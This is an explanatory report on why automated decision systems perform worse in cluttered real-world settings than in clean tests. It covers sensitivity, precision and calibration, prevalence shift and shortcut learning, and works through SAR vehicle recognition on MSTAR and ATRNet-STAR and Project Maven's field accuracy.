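# How automated decision systems degrade from clean to cluttered settings, and which tests predicted it

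## How moving to a cluttered setting changes a system's errors

Automated decision systems are computer programs that sort inputs into categories and then act on the result or pass it to a person. Armies use them to find vehicles in radar and video images, carmakers to brake for pedestrians, hospitals to check scans for disease, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. Most now use machine learning. Developers fit the sorting rule to many labelled examples instead of writing it by hand, then test it on examples they held back.

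Automated decision systems often perform worse in use than in tests. Test images tend to show one object on a plain background in good light, while images from a street or hospital can include crowds, shadows, smudges from a dirty lens and objects that closely resemble the target. Eight documented cases show how much performance systems lost or kept when they moved from clean to cluttered settings: radar recognition of vehicles, the US military's Project Maven, automatic braking for pedestrians, Waymo's driverless cars at freeway construction zones, screening for diabetic eye disease, chest X-ray models at new hospitals, hate speech detection, and the detection of deepfakes (images, video or sound that AI has made or altered).

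In an invented example, a company builds a camera system to find cracked eggs on a packing line. The software gives each egg a score between 0 and 1 and flags the egg for removal if the score passes a threshold the company has set.

### Clutter

Clutter is anything else in the input that can hide, resemble or distract from the thing to be recognised. In egg inspection, a feather may cover a crack, a hair stuck to the shell may look like one, and loose straw on the belt may set off detections where there is no egg. The word comes from the military. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey of methods for finding objects in radar images, notes that the meaning of "target" and "clutter" depends on the application. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), from the US Army Research Laboratory,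 likewise notes that the things that confuse a search for vehicles differ from those that confuse a search for people.

A clean setting means test conditions with few objects, uniform backgrounds, good inputs or pre-selected cases. A cluttered setting means conditions of use with many objects, varied backgrounds, poor inputs and unselected cases. Ratches reports that software that helped soldiers find targets was useful in low clutter but gave an unacceptable number of false alarms in medium to high clutter. The field had no reliable measure of clutter, so whether it was "low" or "high" was a matter of opinion.

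Researchers in other fields have since built measures of clutter. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) combined the number, kind and arrangement of surrounding objects into one measure and tested models that control robot arms. Clutter lowered the models' performance by as much as 34%, and the measure tracked this loss. Models with similar average scores failed in different scenes, so a model's average was a poor predictor of where it would fail.

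### Five measures of error

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. In a system that removes cracked eggs from a conveyor belt, it is the share of cracked eggs removed. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the system leaves unflagged, which here means the share of sound eggs left on the belt. Sound eggs that the system removes are false alarms, so a specificity of 99% means a false-alarm rate of 1%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, or the share of removed eggs that are cracked.

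AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a system ranks cases. It is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If the egg scores are meant as probabilities, about 80 of every 100 eggs scored 0.8 should turn out to be cracked.

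Each of these measures can change while others stay the same. If the cracks get finer but the sound eggs don't change, sensitivity falls and specificity stays the same. If hairs begin to stick to the sound eggs, specificity falls. Precision changes when cracked eggs become rarer, even if the camera handles every egg as before. If every score and the threshold are halved, the system flags the same eggs in the same order, but its stated confidence is now wrong. AUC covers the whole ranking, so reordering eggs far below the threshold can change it without changing which eggs are flagged.

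In practice, much of the trouble arises because a model can still rank cases well in a new setting while its old threshold no longer suits the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from one make of scanner and then applied it to another make. AUC carried over, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity changed. On the worst-affected scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (zero for a useless test, one for a perfect test) was 0.295. The figure rose to 0.651 after the researchers matched the distribution of the new scores to the old, without using any diagnoses. Most of the apparent loss of ability was therefore due to a misplaced threshold. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* similarly reports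 that thresholds that gave about 90% sensitivity on one set of scans gave anything from 74% to 97% on others.

Calibration can fail even when a model still ranks cases well. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients from outside its development data, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

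### What changes in the input

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers built and tested a system on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the true answer. The chance of meeting a particular pair is then

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y)

which is how common each kind of case is, times how cases of that kind look. A shift can alter either factor. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on how each kind of case looks, whereas precision and calibration depend on how common it is as well. Size is no protection: *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind many current products, lists distribution shift among the causes of their unacceptable errors.

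Test sets become clean through routine steps in collecting and preparing data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how this happens in medicine. Quality control removes noisy scans, and recruiting patients by disease or deliberately balancing the classes changes the proportion who are sick. These steps don't apply in deployment, so image quality and the proportion of sick patients change at the same time.

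Extra objects reduce performance most when they look like the target, and a busy scene can sometimes help. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) describes robot-control models working among 0 to 18 extra objects. Their success rate fell steeply when the extras were easy to confuse with the target. In a task of putting a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of extras slightly raised success before more of them lowered it, probably because the models' training scenes were also full of objects. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that blanking out the background had opposite effects on two models that take in both images and text, raising object recognition from 62% to 71% in LLaVA and lowering it from 91% to 76% in InternVL.

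The objects and viewpoints also change, for example to duck eggs or eggs lying on their sides. *SortWaste* (2026), a set of labelled images from industrial waste sorting, includes a clutter score based on the number, variety and overlap of objects. Detection worsened steadily once the score passed 0.4. It was also poor on some uncluttered images, probably because the items were broken, dirty or bent.

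Input quality can also fall, for example when dust settles on the lens or the lights are dim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the common example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. A system's errors can change even when quality doesn't fall. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that made breast scans sharper, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted immediately.

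### Falling prevalence

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the thing sought is present. Developers often test on sets that are half positive, because rare cases are the ones they need to count. In use the share may be one in a thousand. Precision follows from prevalence by Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

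Suppose that the egg system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and that 100,000 eggs pass the camera.

| Conditions | Cracked eggs | Cracked eggs flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, prevalence 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | about 99% |
| Packing line, prevalence 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 999 | about 8.7% |
| The same line, clutter raises false alarms from 1% to 3% | 100 | 95 | 2,997 | about 3.1% |
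| The same clutter also cuts sensitivity to 80% | 100 | 80 | 2,997 | about 2.6% |

The model is the same in the top two rows. A flag multiplies the odds that an egg is cracked by 95 (95% divided by 1%). In the test, the odds started even and rose to 95 to 1. On the line, they start at 1 to 999 and rise to 95 to 999. Clutter triples the false-alarm rate, which cuts the multiplier to about 32 and lowers precision almost in proportion. Clutter also reduces sensitivity, which someone watching only precision would miss because it barely affects precision, but it quadruples the number of cracked eggs that get through, from 5 to 20.

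The precision of real systems falls as the arithmetic predicts. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest among 11 teams to detect early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the gullet. The winning model had an AUC of 0.920. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, its precision was 32% on the full test set, where about 12% of the images were abnormal. When the organisers resampled the same images to one abnormal for every hundred normal, its precision fell to 3.5%, and no team's model reached 4%.

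Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested models for 30 medical imaging tasks on balanced data, then varied only the mix of classes, up to a ratio of ten to one. This worsened calibration and changed the best decision threshold. AUC stayed stable, but accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, differed from its value on the balanced data by as much as 0.18. Recalibrating with only an estimate of the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero.

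Correcting for prevalence assumes that each kind of case still looks the same in the new setting, which is often false. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of patients, because people near the borderline of a disease are the easiest to misclassify and some groups contain far more of them than others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares infected patients from one hospital clinic with patients from an unrelated one. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence, those figures imply a precision of 78%. But a study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower the precision to 50%, so correcting for prevalence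 would have accounted for only part of the loss.

It is hard to tell from a system's outputs alone what caused them to change. If the egg system flags twice as many eggs on Tuesday as on Monday, the hens may have laid more thin-shelled eggs or the lens may be dirty. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes the same ambiguity in hospitals and warns that the remedies are not interchangeable, because simple recalibration for a new prevalence relies on the images being unchanged, and methods that realign scores after a scanner change fail when prevalence has changed.

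### The people around the model

Errors also change outside the model, because people react to its outputs and their routines supply its inputs. A packer who finds only three cracked eggs in every hundred flagged may start waving flagged eggs through, including the cracked ones the software caught. Ratches warns that soldiers may switch off a target recogniser that raises too many false alarms, and that firing at a false target gives away the shooter's position. Jaspers and colleagues note that people searching images overlook rare targets disproportionately often, which makes human checking less reliable.

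*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unaltered AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In a system that predicted which hospital patients would deteriorate, AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. That decline was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.05). Four systems in one organisation cannot establish the cause, but the pattern fits staff entering data later or less completely.

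### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

A shortcut is a cue, other than the property of interest, that separates the classes in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose the egg company's staff photographed cracked eggs on a blue tray in the laboratory and sound eggs on the grey belt. The easiest rule to fit to those pictures is "blue means cracked". On the packing line every egg lies on grey, so a system that learned this rule flags almost nothing and has very high specificity but sensitivity close to zero.

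An internal test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. The egg company sets aside a fifth of its photographs, and the system gets 99% of them right because the cracked eggs lie on blue trays, as they do in the training photographs. The score is higher still if staff took two pictures of each egg and one ended up in the training data and the other in the test data. Castro and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers use "validation set" for data they consult during training to monitor progress, which is much weaker evidence than a clinician might expect from the word "validation".

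External validation tests the system on data from a source that played no part in training. The company obtains photographs from a second packing station, where cracked and sound eggs share a grey belt, and the system's score falls sharply. If the second station also put cracked eggs on blue trays, the test would not reveal that the system relies on tray colour. If its inspectors passed hairline cracks as sound, some apparent errors would be disagreements about labels. If its photographs were as tidy as the first station's, a good score would be little evidence that the system can handle straw and feathers.

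A silent trial is closer to real use. The company runs the system on live cases in the setting where it will operate, without letting its outputs affect decisions. The camera records the moving belt and the system logs its flags, while inspectors grade the eggs as usual. The background, lighting and prevalence are therefore real. However, the packers never see the flags, so the trial cannot show how they would respond after many false alarms.

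## Radar recognition of vehicles: from open fields to factories and streets

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from an aircraft or satellite, even at night or through cloud. The radar sends pulses out to one side as it flies and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives a distance, and a computer combines echoes from many points along the flight path to make the image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Armies want software to search these images because aircraft collect more than people can read. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a team of seven image analysts and a supervisor who take about thirty minutes to produce one report on missile launchers and vehicles.

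In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal surfaces and corners reflect the pulse straight back, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulse cannot reach. The pattern changes with the direction the vehicle faces and with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. Clutter also interferes in ways that have no counterpart in photographs. The top of a tree is closer to the radar than its foot, so its echo arrives earlier and the tree appears to lie across whatever stands in front of it (layover). Some of the pulse also bounces between the vehicle and the ground (multipath), which puts part of the vehicle's signal in what looks like background.

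The published results come from test flights over parked vehicles and from laboratories, not from military operations.

### Searching countryside and town

Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that works for the US military, built a complete search system in the early 1990s. *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance of a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Halversen and colleagues, 1995) describes running it over two areas with very different clutter.

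The system works in three stages. It begins by looking for bright spots. It compares each pixel's brightness *X* with the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of a ring of nearby ground, and keeps the pixel if

(X − m) ÷ s > K

where *K* is a threshold that the engineers choose. Because *m* and *s* come from the nearby ground, an object has to be brighter to stand out in bright, uneven surroundings. Next, the system measures the size, texture, contrast and polarisation of each bright object and discards those unlike a vehicle. (Polarisation is the direction in which a radar wave vibrates. Metal plates that meet at right angles alter it in a recognisable way, and trees have few such corners.) Finally, it compares each remaining object with 72 stored views of a tank and 72 of a howitzer, a large artillery gun. If none matches closely enough, it labels the object clutter. The engineers cropped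 the stored views just outside the vehicle, so the ground around it had little influence on the match.

Researchers chose the system's settings using 56 km² of mixed countryside around Stockbridge, New York, with trees, roads, buildings and power lines. They then ran it with the same settings on 18 km² at Ayer, Massachusetts, which consisted almost entirely of houses, vehicles, railways and roads. At the final threshold, the system accepted 122 of 136 test images of tanks and howitzers under camouflage nets, a sensitivity of 90%.

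| After this stage | False alarms, Stockbridge | Per km² | False alarms, Ayer | Per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spots | 3,457 | 62 | 4,133 | 230 |
| Size, texture and polarisation | 709 | 13 | 1,019 | 57 |
| Comparison with stored views | 6 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.17 |

The town produced almost four times as many bright spots per square kilometre as the countryside, and the gap was slightly wider after the second stage. The comparison with stored views then removed nearly all the remaining spots. With only six and three false alarms left, the final rates are too close to tell apart, so this measure shows no clear drop in performance. The Ayer result is more trustworthy than the Stockbridge one, which is inflated because the engineers tried every combination of three or more measurements on the test data and kept the best.

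Even these rates could overwhelm an analyst in a large search. Over 10,000 km², they would produce about 1,100 or 1,700 false alarms. If the area held 100 tanks and the system found 90, only 5% to 8% of its detections would be tanks.

The Ayer test measured only one kind of harm from clutter, which was how often the system mistook something in a town for a tank or howitzer. The target images came from Stockbridge, so the test could not show whether the system would find a tank parked against a house. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) reports an earlier test that gives some idea of the effect of hiding a vehicle. The system found every uncamouflaged vehicle but only 70% of those under radar camouflage. It missed most of the others at the first step, because the nets had made them too dim. The perfect score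 is not a fair baseline, since the engineers had set up the system on those same uncamouflaged vehicles.

Image quality had a much larger effect on false alarms than the town did. When Novak and colleagues reprocessed the Stockbridge images from a resolution of one foot to one metre, false alarms rose from 6 to 1,115 at the same sensitivity. When they kept the fine resolution but used only one polarisation, there were 229 false alarms. With both the coarser resolution and the single polarisation, there were 12,610. At one metre the system also classified most of the howitzers as tanks.

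### MSTAR and its operating conditions

In the 1990s, the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a programme called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). According to Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, it set out to recognise vehicles by predicting how each would look in a given situation, rather than by comparing new images with a library of measured ones, which ties a system to the situations in the library. The programme's public images became such a library, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, estimate that more than half of studies of target recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) still rely on them.

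Each image in the usual MSTAR test shows one of ten military vehicles, such as a T-72 tank or a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier, in the centre of a patch of grass. The software only has to name the vehicle, not find it, and it cannot raise a false alarm. The test therefore leaves out most of what the Lincoln Laboratory system had to do.

Under the standard operating condition, developers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. Extended operating conditions involve greater differences, including larger changes of angle, turned turrets, added or missing equipment, partly hidden vehicles, layover, and different variants of the same vehicle model.

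Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, describe three years of regular independent evaluations. Evaluators came to assess how far a recogniser extends to new conditions, and how well it performs with a longer list of vehicles, separately from ordinary accuracy. Worrell, Parker and Bryant describe experiments that trained recognisers on one variant of a vehicle and tested them on another. For some vehicles, the radar signature varied enough within a single model to make recognition difficult, and templates that mixed several variants gave better results.

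Most later work reported results for the standard condition, where deep neural networks now score about 99%. Researchers had little choice because the public data were limited. Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from one location and were taken at angles of 15° or 17°, and that some vehicles are missing at other angles. Researchers usually simulate a hidden vehicle by setting part of the image to zero, which looks quite different from the effect of a real wall or tree.

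### What the grass gave away

*ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) gave an early warning about these scores. It showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared, so the ground around a vehicle helped identify it. Networks trained on ordinary photographs take similar shortcuts.

Schumacher and Rosenbach also compared their MSTAR results with results on images from the British defence company QinetiQ. The QinetiQ set has about 4,000 images of nine vehicles at the same resolution as MSTAR, but unlike in MSTAR, the vehicles are off-centre and the clutter is strong. Schumacher and Rosenbach warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions. The two sets also differ in their vehicles and radars, so a difference in score cannot be attributed to clutter alone.

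Later experiments tried to measure how much each part of the image contributes to recognition. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden, and to 33% with the clutter hidden. Results varied widely between vehicles. From the vehicle alone, the network recognised 99% of ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles but 6% of BTR-70s. From the clutter alone, it recognised 70% of the BTR-70s.

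*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) instead trained a separate network for each kind of masked image. With only a thin frame of ground around the edge, a network reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the central square containing the vehicle, it reached 98.5%, close to the 99.1% from whole images.

These figures are much higher than those from Belloni and colleagues, but the two sets don't necessarily conflict, because the methods measure different things. Training on masked images shows how much information each region holds, while masking only the test images shows how an existing network responds to losing a region. In the second case, part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar black patches. Together, the experiments suggest that the vehicle alone is enough to identify the class, but that a network trained on whole images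 may also come to depend on the background.

Belloni and colleagues point out that some of the useful background signal could be multipath echoes from the vehicle itself. Shaya's results make that unlikely as the main explanation. Such echoes should be strongest close to the vehicle, yet enlarging the blank square from 64 to 96 pixels a side only reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 73.3%. Shaya also cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the clutter in the test images cut accuracy to 50–60%.

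A classifier can still recognise vehicles against new backgrounds when the task is small. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) noted in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* that some methods classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden. The same research group built a laboratory dataset from three scale-model vehicles, with different backgrounds and turret positions in the training and test images. A network trained only on the original images scored 78.5%, and one also trained on shifted and artificially noisy copies scored 92.5%. Telling three scale models apart in a laboratory is much easier than searching a battlefield, but the gain from varied training images is large.

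### From bare ground to factories, streets and trees

ATRNet-STAR was meant to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues used radar on drones to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: sandstone, bare soil, a factory, a city and woodland. They used four depression angles, two radar bands and four polarisations, and cropped the images so that the vehicle was not always in the centre. The dataset has about 97,000 distinct images (the published total of 194,324 includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems).

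The standard test uses a random 70% of the images for training and the other 30% for testing. The scene-change test uses the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and the three cluttered ones for testing. It is closer to external validation, although the radar, the vehicle types and the labelling team stay the same.

Liu and colleagues ran ten classifiers through both tests. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 96% on the standard test and from 13% to 34% on the scene change. Scores on the standard test barely predicted which classifiers would do best on new scenes, with a rank correlation of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order. ConvNeXt, a network developed for photographs, fell from 96.0% to 16.5%. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, ranked fifth on the standard test but first on the new scenes, falling from 89.1% to 33.6%. Two methods that use the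 phase of the radar wave as well as its strength had the next-best results on the new scenes.

These falls mix two changes, because the scene-change test also has less than a third as many training images as the standard test. Shaya gives a closer comparison by testing the same ConvNeXt networks on held-out images from their training scenes and on the new scenes. Each network saw one kind of input, in training and testing alike:

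- the whole image
- the background, with an 80-pixel square around the vehicle set to zero
- the vehicle, with everything outside that square set to zero
- the position of the square, with no radar image at all

The last is a check on the method, because the vehicles are off-centre and the square's position might itself indicate the class. The square is the same size for every vehicle, so it cannot indicate the vehicle's size.

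| Input | Training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Position only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

Random guessing among 40 classes would be right 2.5% of the time. On the training scenes, the background alone was enough to identify the vehicle three times in four. On new scenes, the background was nearly useless, and a network did better without it than with the whole image.

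The same controls showed that a shortcut was available before anyone tried a new scene, because background alone scored 63.3% on the standard test. But they did not predict the size of the loss. The vehicle-only score was 87.3% on the standard test and 30.8% after a change of scene.

### A model trained on radar images

ConvNeXt's starting weights came from photographs, so a model first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 SAR images and trained it to fill in the gaps. Shaya adapted it to both datasets and repeated the controls.

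In the standard tests on whole images, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on MSTAR and about 91% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 6 points higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4 points higher on ATRNet-STAR. On the new scenes, it too did better without the background, scoring 26.1% from the vehicle alone and 16.8% from whole images.

Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that training a model to fill in gaps teaches it a great deal about the texture of terrain, which helps within one collection of images and misleads it elsewhere. The background-only scores show that SARATR-X can extract more from the ground when the vehicle is absent, but not how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is present. It is also unclear which network copes better with new scenes, since Liu and colleagues used different training settings and found SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt,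 19.5% to 16.5%. Performance on new scenes was poor with both sets of settings.

### The cost of a new viewing angle

Recognition can also collapse on familiar ground when the radar's depression angle changes. Shaya trained networks at some depression angles and tested them at others, with all five scenes in both sets and the same number of images per class each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored about 87% on held-out images from that angle, but 58% at an angle 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

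Accuracy varied a good deal around the averages. It was 71% after a move from 30° to 45°, but 42% after a move from 45° to 60°. Shadows, layover and the parts of the vehicle that reflect most strongly all change with the angle, perhaps fastest when the radar points steeply down. Training at two or three angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed, because each angle then had fewer images. More images at every angle might help, but Shaya did not test this.

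Another experiment imitated a military reference library that lacks some vehicles at some angles. Thirty of the 40 vehicles had training images at the test angle, and the other ten did not. With a 45° gap between their training and test angles, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. The network labeled 89.5% of the ten vehicles' images as one of the other thirty, more than the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate the appearance of vehicles at that angle with the thirty it had seen there.

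This error is dangerous because the system names a known vehicle when it should report that it can't identify the vehicle. Accuracy on the thirty library vehicles was 69%, so someone checking only those would see little sign of the problem. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes that the software measure the gap between that angle and the angle of each candidate's nearest reference image, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

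### Where the 74 points went

Accuracy was 74 points lower on the new scenes than on the training scenes. Removing the background recovered 8 of those points. On this evidence, misleading background caused a small part of the loss.

The 8 points may be an underestimate, because about two-thirds of the "vehicle-only" image was still background. A typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels square, but the mask left a square 80 pixels a side visible. HDANet's relative success also suggests that a network might gain more by separating the vehicle from the ground precisely, although HDANet's accuracy on the new scenes was still only 33.6%.

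Some of the 74 points probably reflect a starting score that was too high. The sandstone scene has 15,360 training images, one for each combination of 40 vehicles, 4 depression angles, 12 directions, 2 bands and 4 polarisations. The four polarisations of a view can look much alike. Shaya got the 96.8% by testing on a held-out tenth of these images. Unless the split kept all versions of a view together, almost every held-out image had a near-duplicate among those the network had already seen.

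Other results from Liu and colleagues show how much this could matter. ConvNeXt scored 83% when trained on one polarisation and tested on the others, but 21% when trained on vehicles facing a sixth of the possible directions and tested on the rest. A network can therefore do well on new versions of familiar views and badly on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on fresh views in the simple scenes could be well below 96.8%. In that case, moving to cluttered scenes would have lowered accuracy by less than 74 points, though 22.8% would still be a poor result.

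The finer spacing of viewing directions in the city probably explains little of its difficulty. The drones imaged vehicles there at 5° intervals, compared with 30° in the training scenes, so many city images show a vehicle from a direction missing from training. But the factory flights also used 30° intervals, and accuracy there was only 1.7 points higher than in the city.

The training scenes were also unbalanced. Only 11 of the 40 vehicles appeared on bare soil, so the other 29 had a single training background, and a network could learn to associate bare soil with those 11. The woodland images also contain only 11 types, which allows a rough check of whether a second training background helped. If they are the same 11, the network had seen them on two kinds of ground, yet accuracy was lowest in woodland. Either the second simple scene helped little or the trees outweighed its benefit.

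Trees and buildings change the vehicle's own appearance in radar images as well as its surroundings. Liu and colleagues compare images of one SUV taken from the same angles in different scenes. At the factory, the radar shadows of buildings and roadside trees can cover the vehicle and weaken its echoes. In woodland, layover from nearby trees adds echoes on top of it. Removing the background cannot undo these effects. Shaya's results fit this account, since removing the background gained 8 or 9 points in the city and factory but only 4 in woodland. Changes in the vehicle's echoes are the most plausible cause of much of the remaining loss, though neither study measured their share directly.

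It is also unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from clutter and how much from changing location at all, because the scene-change test always goes from simple to cluttered ground. Training on sandstone and testing on bare soil, with the eleven vehicles that appear on both, would show how much accuracy drops in a new but equally uncluttered scene. If it dropped almost as much as in the scene-change test, extra trees and buildings would be a poor explanation for the results.

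Even in a town, the Lincoln Laboratory system had an easier classification task than the ATRNet-STAR networks. It had to tell two military vehicles from houses and cars, whereas the networks had to tell 40 civilian vehicles from one another. It could also reject an object that matched nothing, and the town test included no tank with a tree lying across it.

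## Project Maven: object detection moved from desert to jungle and snow

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in images from drones and satellites. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Unlike the radar systems in published tests, Maven has been used in wars, sometimes far from where its developers collected their training images.

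Public evidence about Maven's accuracy is thin. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Most of the figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book, *Project Maven*, draws on hundreds of interviews. The figures were published without the test reports behind them.

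### From a detection to a strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven's detection software is separate from Maven Smart System, the platform that displays its results. The detection software consists of computer-vision models that find and label objects in live video from drones and satellites. The platform, built by the data company Palantir, draws a yellow box around each possible target and also puts radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on the same map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources.

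After an analyst checks the software's label, a user can use one program to select the target, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the developers counted six points in this process where a person had been involved. By 2023–24, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

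The analyst's check can catch a false detection, but it does little about a missed one. If the software misses a tank, it doesn't draw a box for the analyst to check.

### Somalia and Afghanistan

The first models reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain was probably not their main problem. The software analysed each frame of video separately, and its labels flickered when it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, it labelled clouds as flying school buses.

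The operators soon disconnected the software. Maven then sent someone who understood analysts' work to help them adjust it. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a later raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

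Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, gives a much better figure of about 80% accuracy one week into the first combat trials. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and bushes as vehicles. Its sensitivity is 80%, but 56% of its detections are wrong. Neither source explains how the detections were scored.

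Errors continued in Afghanistan in 2018, where the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings, but it could also be much faster than a person. Shortly before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. One clip is little evidence of how often Maven would detect a bystander.

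Accuracy also depends on how finely the software has to sort objects. Manson says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found detailed categories too hard in one early case and used only two, people and vehicles. The difference between a weapon and a grocery basket might be only three pixels. Merging categories can raise a model's score because confusing a man with a child no longer counts as an error, but a commander can't tell from the label "person" whether someone is a lawful target.

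### Jungle and snow

*Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan, where the ground behind people was dry and yellowish, to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was dense jungle. Manson told The Wire China that the models had "30 percent accuracy or lower" in the Philippines, but that the objects were different there too, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the jungle.

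It is also unclear whether a "success" meant finding a person who was there (sensitivity) or being right about a detection (precision). If it meant precision, the rate could have fallen partly because people were rarer in the Philippine footage. Neither account gives a date for the tests or the number of images.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models now had to find tanks, often in snow, and the US relied heavily on satellite images. Manson told The Wire China that the models failed to recognise tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

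*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats Bloomberg's figures for the best-known comparison of Maven with people. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell to 30% in snow. Even without snow, Maven therefore made about two and a half times as many errors as the soldiers. Manson says the team had no human baseline in the project's early years.

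Of the results in Maven's record, the snow figure comes closest to measuring the effect of background, because it seems to compare the same software on the same kind of target. But snow also lies on the tank itself, so it changes the target too. York does not say when the tests took place, how many images they used, or whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones. It is also unclear how well the soldiers did in snow.

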